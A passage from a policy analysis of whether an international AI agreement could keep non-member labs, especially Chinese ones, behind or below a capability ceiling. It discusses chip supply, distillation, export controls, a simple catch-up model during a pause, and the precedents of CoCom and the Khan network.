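Early signs suggest that the rule is affecting the market. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. If a lab got half its computing power from abroad and lost that half, G would double and its lag would grow by three to four months, for g between 10 and 15. Moonshot expects its release interval to double from six months to 12 or more, which suggests a similar effect, since its newest model would be three months older on average.

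### Chinese chips and more efficient methods

China could narrow the gap by making its own chips, but for now it makes few. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei makes fewer chips and each is weaker, so their total computing power is about 1/25 that of Nvidia's (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

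The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. In 2026 Huawei also relies on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply that year, it would reach only about 11%.

China is not short of electricity for AI. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. The site has the computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, which is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, but still enough for a large training run.

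Chinese companies say they can already train big models on domestic chips. Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If those accelerators were about as powerful as Huawei's average 2026 chip, the cluster would equal roughly 29,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at a higher cost, but expects them to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented.

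Domestic chips may be better suited to RL than you would expect from their raw speed. When a model generates text, the chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's Ascend 950DT moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, although it does less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar. Generating attempts takes most of the compute in RL, so a lab could use Huawei chips for that and save its Nvidia chips for pre-training. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

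American policy could also narrow the gap. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in a year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An agreement that relied on a large G would therefore work only if its members kept refusing such sales.

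More efficient methods are the other way to catch up. A shortage of chips gives Chinese labs a strong reason to save compute, and Epoch AI notes that a lab with small training runs can more easily risk one on an unusual design, because it loses less if it fails. Moonshot says that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. But K2 came out a year earlier, and the field as a whole improves roughly threefold a year, so this gain would do more to keep Moonshot from falling further behind than to close the gap. Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, so American labs can study K3's design and use whatever works.

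## Whether an agreement can contain labs outside it

Containment could mean keeping outside labs a certain time behind the members, or keeping them below a certain level of capability. Let F(t) be the capability of the members' best model at time t, and O(t) that of the best outside model. For an agreement that has to work until time T, the two claims are

O(t) ≤ F(t − L) for all t up to T

O(t) < C for all t up to T

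Under the first, outside labs stay at least L months behind, and under the second, they stay below capability C. Which one an agreement needs depends on its purpose. A lag could be enough for an agreement about hacking, because six months' notice might let software companies fix most of the flaws that a new model can find. An agreement to prevent AI that can design a pandemic virus needs a ceiling, because the virus would be just as dangerous six months later.

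### Members keep advancing and selling access

This is close to the present situation, so the record since 2023 is a fair guide. Chinese labs have been about seven months behind the frontier on average, and rarely less than four. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise puts the lag at several months or more. A promise to keep outside labs at least four months behind would almost always have held, but a promise to keep them a year behind would usually have failed.

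A much longer lag would require a far larger advantage in compute. By the lag formula, if the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the channels triple an outside lab's effective compute, members need 300 times the outside lab's compute to keep a two-year lead. Even with every channel closed, they would need 100 times as much. In 2025, Anthropic had between 11 and 22 times as much compute as MiniMax and Z.ai. Members that keep selling access can count on a lead of some months, but they can't enforce a ceiling, because the outside labs will pass any fixed level a few months after the members do.

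### Members advance but restrict access

Restricting access to a model weakens distillation, and a lab six months behind would gain almost nothing from distilling a model that had been withheld for a year. But it is hard to give some users access while denying it to others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials.

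Interconnected, a newsletter whose author had visited most of the leading Chinese labs, predicts that gated releases would set those labs back only temporarily. It argues that labs distil because they are short of good training data. China has no data supplier equivalent to Scale or Surge, so independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil instead, while labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business. If distillation were blocked, demand would create a Chinese data industry, which is far easier to build than a chip industry. The author also suggests that letting some distillation continue could help keep a rival behind, reasoning that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher, but concedes that resourceful developers may overtake the leader anyway.

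The general argument is plausible, but the contrast between independent labs and big companies has not held up well. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign against Claude to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi. Alibaba has shopping data and Xiaomi has phone data, but both evidently still wanted Claude's reasoning.

Restricted access could also widen the gap. RAND has modelled competing blocs that differ in their technology, how widely they use it and how much hardware and capital they have. Followers catch up with the leader under some conditions, but under others the leader's AI speeds up its own research, or wide use pays for more investment, until the followers can no longer catch up. Members that kept their best models for their own researchers would be aiming for that lasting lead.

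A rival power might not wait for that to happen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, and that each could sabotage the other's data centres through hacking, corrupt insiders or, as a last resort, missiles. If they are right, containing China more effectively would also be more dangerous. This prediction is untested. China has not publicly attacked an American AI project, but it has also never been several years behind.

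### Members pause

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) raised the possibility that China would not join a slowdown.

During a pause, months are no longer a useful measure of how far behind an outside lab is. If members stop for two years, a lab that was six months behind and makes no progress will be two and a half years behind by the calendar, but it will still need only six months of progress at the old pace to catch up. The only thing worth promising is a ceiling on outside labs' capabilities, and the natural ceiling is the level at which the members stopped.

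*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how long such a ceiling would last. In its main example, a follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge and abilities from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 12 months.

A simple equation gives nearly the same answer. Let x be the outside lab's gap, in months of progress at the frontier's old pace. The frontier moves at speed v, where 1 is the old pace. The lab's own research moves it forward at speed a, and the channels add b for every month of gap, because a lab that is further behind has more to copy:

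dx/dt = v − a − bx

A lab that holds steady at six months behind, with 81% of its progress coming from the channels, has a = 0.19 and b = 0.81/6 = 0.135. When members stop, v drops to 0 and the lab draws level after

ln((a + 6b)/a) / b = ln(1/0.19) / 0.135 = 12.3 months

The 81% is an assumption, and it may be too high. Fedasiuk credits DeepSeek's breakthrough with R1, and Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents, mainly to the labs' own research. The table therefore also shows the result if the channels supplied only half of the progress:

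| Months the outside lab needs | Channels supply 81% | Channels supply 50% |
|---|---|---|
| To draw level, channels open | 12 | 8 |
| To draw level, channels half as strong | 17 | 10 |
| To draw level, channels closed | 32 | 12 |
| To get six months' progress beyond that | 32 | 12 |

Distillation, published research, talent and espionage help a lab catch up with the frontier but do little to take it further. While members keep advancing, a lab that relies on copying cannot use it to overtake them. If members pause, the same lab reaches the frontier within about a year and then advances at the speed of its own research. The more it had relied on copying, the slower that progress would be.

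Closing the channels at the start of a pause therefore helps most against a lab that depends on them. It would gain 20 months in the first column and only about four in the second.

Slowing down has a similar effect to stopping. If members halved their pace, then under the equation the outside lab's gap would shrink to 2.3 months of progress, and the lab would draw level only seven months into a later pause. If members advanced more slowly than the lab does through its own research, the lab would overtake them. *Agreements Have a Clock* reaches the same two conclusions in general form.

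Benchmark scores suggest a similar timescale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Kimi K3 had in July. A Chinese lab starting from K3's score and improving at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year would reach Fable 5.2's score in about September 2027, ten months after Fable 5.2 did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is less optimistic, estimating that an American pause would gain around six months.

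The outside lab could be faster than the equation implies for two reasons. First, if members kept selling access to their frozen models, the lab could use them not just for distillation but also to write its training code and run its experiments. Second, the equation assumes the lab's own research runs at a constant speed, but that research will speed up if the lab keeps adding chips.

On the other hand, the lab might not want to go much further. Brookings describes the Chinese government's aim as using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, rather than building AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. A government with that aim might not pay for enormous training runs once it had caught up. But Moonshot and DeepSeek have their own ambitions, and members would be relying on an aim that Beijing could change at any time.

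### What members could require of one another

Members could act on every channel, but each measure costs somebody money or freedom, and a single weak member could undo most of them:

| Channel | Possible obligation | Who would pay | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Shared customer checks, staged release | Providers, and customers who must prove who they are | One provider with lax checks |
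| Publications and open weights | Review before publication, no release above a set capability | Universities, start-ups, safety researchers | One upload, which nobody can recall |
| Recruitment | Paid breaks between jobs, limits on work for outside labs | Researchers and their employers | A member that won't enforce the limits |
| Theft | A minimum security level | Labs, in money and slower research | The least secure lab with a frontier model |
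| Chips | Export licences, checks on cloud customers | Chip makers and countries that host data centres | One cloud company or transit country |

Customer checks work only if providers share the results. If four providers each blocked 99% of a lab's requests and a fifth blocked half, the lab would use the fifth. A shared register of banned customers would help, and so would a rule that no provider may serve a customer that another has traced to an outside lab. Hendrycks and colleagues favour "know your customer" rules like those used for dangerous biological materials, with fewer restrictions for organisations that have proved who they are. These rules would be hardest on individuals and small foreign companies.

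Staged release would give vetted customers access first and others later. This gives defenders a head start and delays distillation by the same amount, but the provider loses sales in the meantime and every vetted customer is another possible source of leaks.

Security has the same weakness as customer checks. If labs in three member countries have equally capable models, a thief needs to steal only one, so spending more on the best-protected lab achieves little. The minimum security standard has to apply to every company that holds such a model, including cloud companies that host it.

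The cost of chip controls falls largely on the countries that gain least from an agreement. Malaysia has no frontier lab to protect, but its data centres would lose Chinese tenants. Members would probably have to compensate such countries, for instance with guaranteed access to chips. Otherwise a country could leave the agreement and take all the business the others had turned away.

### How existing proposals treat non-members

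The most detailed draft treaty comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and inspects every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. Members would refuse almost all sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to non-members, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips.

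A non-member could still rent chips in a member country, but inspectors would monitor how it used them. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on non-members renting chips or querying models as a further step. For a pause, the ban on querying looks essential, because without it members would keep selling an outside lab access to the best models it could distill from.

The draft also deals with leaks of research, by placing extraordinary controls on the field. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

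*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade. An international body would certify countries, rather than companies, that regulate AI properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to export chips to them. A "no undercut" rule, borrowed from existing arms export groups, would stop an uncertified country from turning to another seller after one had refused it. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would not be allowed to serve unlicensed AI companies.

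This would put strong pressure on a small country with an AI company that wants foreign customers. It would be very hard to apply against China, because as China puts AI into its factories, a ban on goods whose production involved uncertified AI could come to cover most of what it exports. An import ban would put no pressure on a secret government lab, which has nothing to sell. Trager and colleagues also warn that if an important market left, others might follow and the scheme could collapse.

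Inspections could leak a company's methods, because inspectors may learn them while checking how it trains its models. Some countries are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore have each country's own regulator inspect its companies. This protects secrets but requires members to trust one another's regulators.

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. For rival superpowers, they rely instead on the threat of sabotage. Chips could check their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut down in the wrong country, though this wouldn't reveal who was renting them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to secure AI companies against the most capable states, partly because more than a tenth of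 the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens and removing them would send that talent abroad.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement also allows members to use force against a dangerous project, whether or not the country hosting it has joined. Members would start with sanctions, then move to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state must give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters before it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

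*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that containment may fail. The agreement it proposes would last five years and allow members to withdraw, largely because, according to the paper, a country that never signed has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The short term and the right to withdraw make joining less risky, but each member knows that the others may leave as soon as an outside lab gets close to the frontier.

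### CoCom and the Khan network

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee in Paris, CoCom, to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and each member enforced the shared lists of restricted technology under its own laws. Any member could veto an exception.

CoCom coincided with a long Soviet lag in computing. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, which had first reached customers in 1965. Their versions appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/360's successor. Copying gave the Soviet Union usable computers but kept it a generation behind, and distillation might do the same for labs outside an agreement. The planned economy probably contributed at least as much to the Soviet lag as the embargo did.

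The best-known breach involved companies in two member countries. Between 1982 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the machines. CoCom learned of the sale from an employee of a trading company after the machines had arrived. Analysts still dispute how much the sale helped the Soviets, since their submarines were already becoming quieter.

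A panel of the US National Academies estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone.

The second precedent is Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm from 1972 to 1975 and copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He also took lists of the companies that made the parts. With his help, Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the early 1980s. European firms sold it many of the components, often legally, because export controls covered complete centrifuges better than their parts.

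Khan then became a supplier. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by 2003, when officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the next year.

The non-proliferation regime failed to contain Pakistan, but it did slow the spread of weapons. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts, and even plans for a bomb, from A.Q. Khan's network, but never got an enrichment plant working. Iran first enriched uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006, nearly two decades after its first dealings with the network. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today.

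Both cases suggest that controls on equipment can hold back a country that already has the designs. They also suggest that an agreement should address what an outsider passes on. Khan needed factories, middlemen and ships to supply three customers, whereas a Chinese lab that publishes its weights supplies everyone at once, and the recipients don't have to build anything.

An AI agreement would have to find and close a breach much faster, however. Pakistan took about seven years to turn stolen designs into weapons-grade uranium, and CoCom's members could spend months arguing over a licence, but AI labs need about seven months to match a competitor's model.

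### The case for relying on chips

Supporters of compute controls can concede almost every point about leaks and still argue that an outside lab needs chips, which few companies can make. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Anthropic similarly argues that the United States and its allies already have the advantage over China and mainly need to avoid helping it catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that policy, but this doesn't make its argument wrong.

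A group of countries that could run such controls is also beginning to form. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine other participants in the Pax Silica initiative agreed to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies and supply chains. The Chinese state-owned newspaper dismisses the pact as political.

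How well this works depends on the outsider. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, other runs would take:

| Chips available | 10²⁴ operations (the draft treaty's limit) | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Under 4 months |

The larger run would use 25 times as much compute as Epoch AI's rough estimate for o1. A country that had smuggled in 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in two weeks, but could not realistically train at the larger scale. China is in the second row because Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia alone has roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Chip controls can therefore contain most countries but only slow China.

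Even for the first row, the protection fades if methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in five years, and the 32-year run would take 48 days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, but their restrictions would do little if Chinese labs stayed outside the agreement and kept publishing.

### The case that leaks allow only a delay

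Lawfare argues that knowledge leaks and that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. OpenAI, for example, was a small lab when it used Google's published Transformer design to overtake Google. On this view, followers learn from every success at the frontier, and no set of controls can prevent that for long.

The history supports the claim that progress at the frontier pulls followers along, but it doesn't show that faster progress shrinks the lead. American models have improved more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared, and Chinese models have stayed several months behind. Leaks also wouldn't get an outsider past a frontier that had stopped moving.

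That containment of China would be temporary is harder to dispute, but a delay can be all an agreement needs. If members wanted a year to secure power grids and hospitals against a new kind of cyberattack, or to finish a particular set of safety tests, a pause with the channels closed might be enough, though it would not give them the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

### The case for bringing China in

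If chip controls can contain everyone except China, the remaining option is to include China in the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would hold until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. Enforcement elsewhere could make it last much longer, because the two countries and their partners would control nearly all the chips. China's membership would also affect the other channels, because Chinese labs publish most of the best open-weight models. If they stopped, a lab in a third country would have few good alternatives.

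In September 2026, the US and China agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which falls far short of a limit on training (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a stronger pact is possible without trust if it has agreed warning signs and brakes that each side can enforce. Restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident that the other is also holding back.

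An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China would join such an agreement in order to cheat. According to the essay, the courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese labs didn't. The essay also argues that the United States would lose more from a limit because China is behind.

This is a serious objection to an agreement without inspections, but a weaker argument for leaving China out, since a non-member can do openly whatever a cheating member has to hide. Membership could still help a cheating member by giving it chips, foreign partners and a view of other members' methods. To limit this, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires American and Chinese consent for every sale of chip-making machines, even between members.

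Bringing a country into the agreement doesn't permanently solve the problem either, even if it complies at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a pause that both powers obey while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that began to cheat at the start would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years of full compliance, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have more chips. The paper applies this to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would have less time to detect a violation with each year of that pause unless members also limited the growth in chips. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition cap the number of AI chips its members make each year, which would slow the loss of warning time but also restrict ordinary uses of AI.
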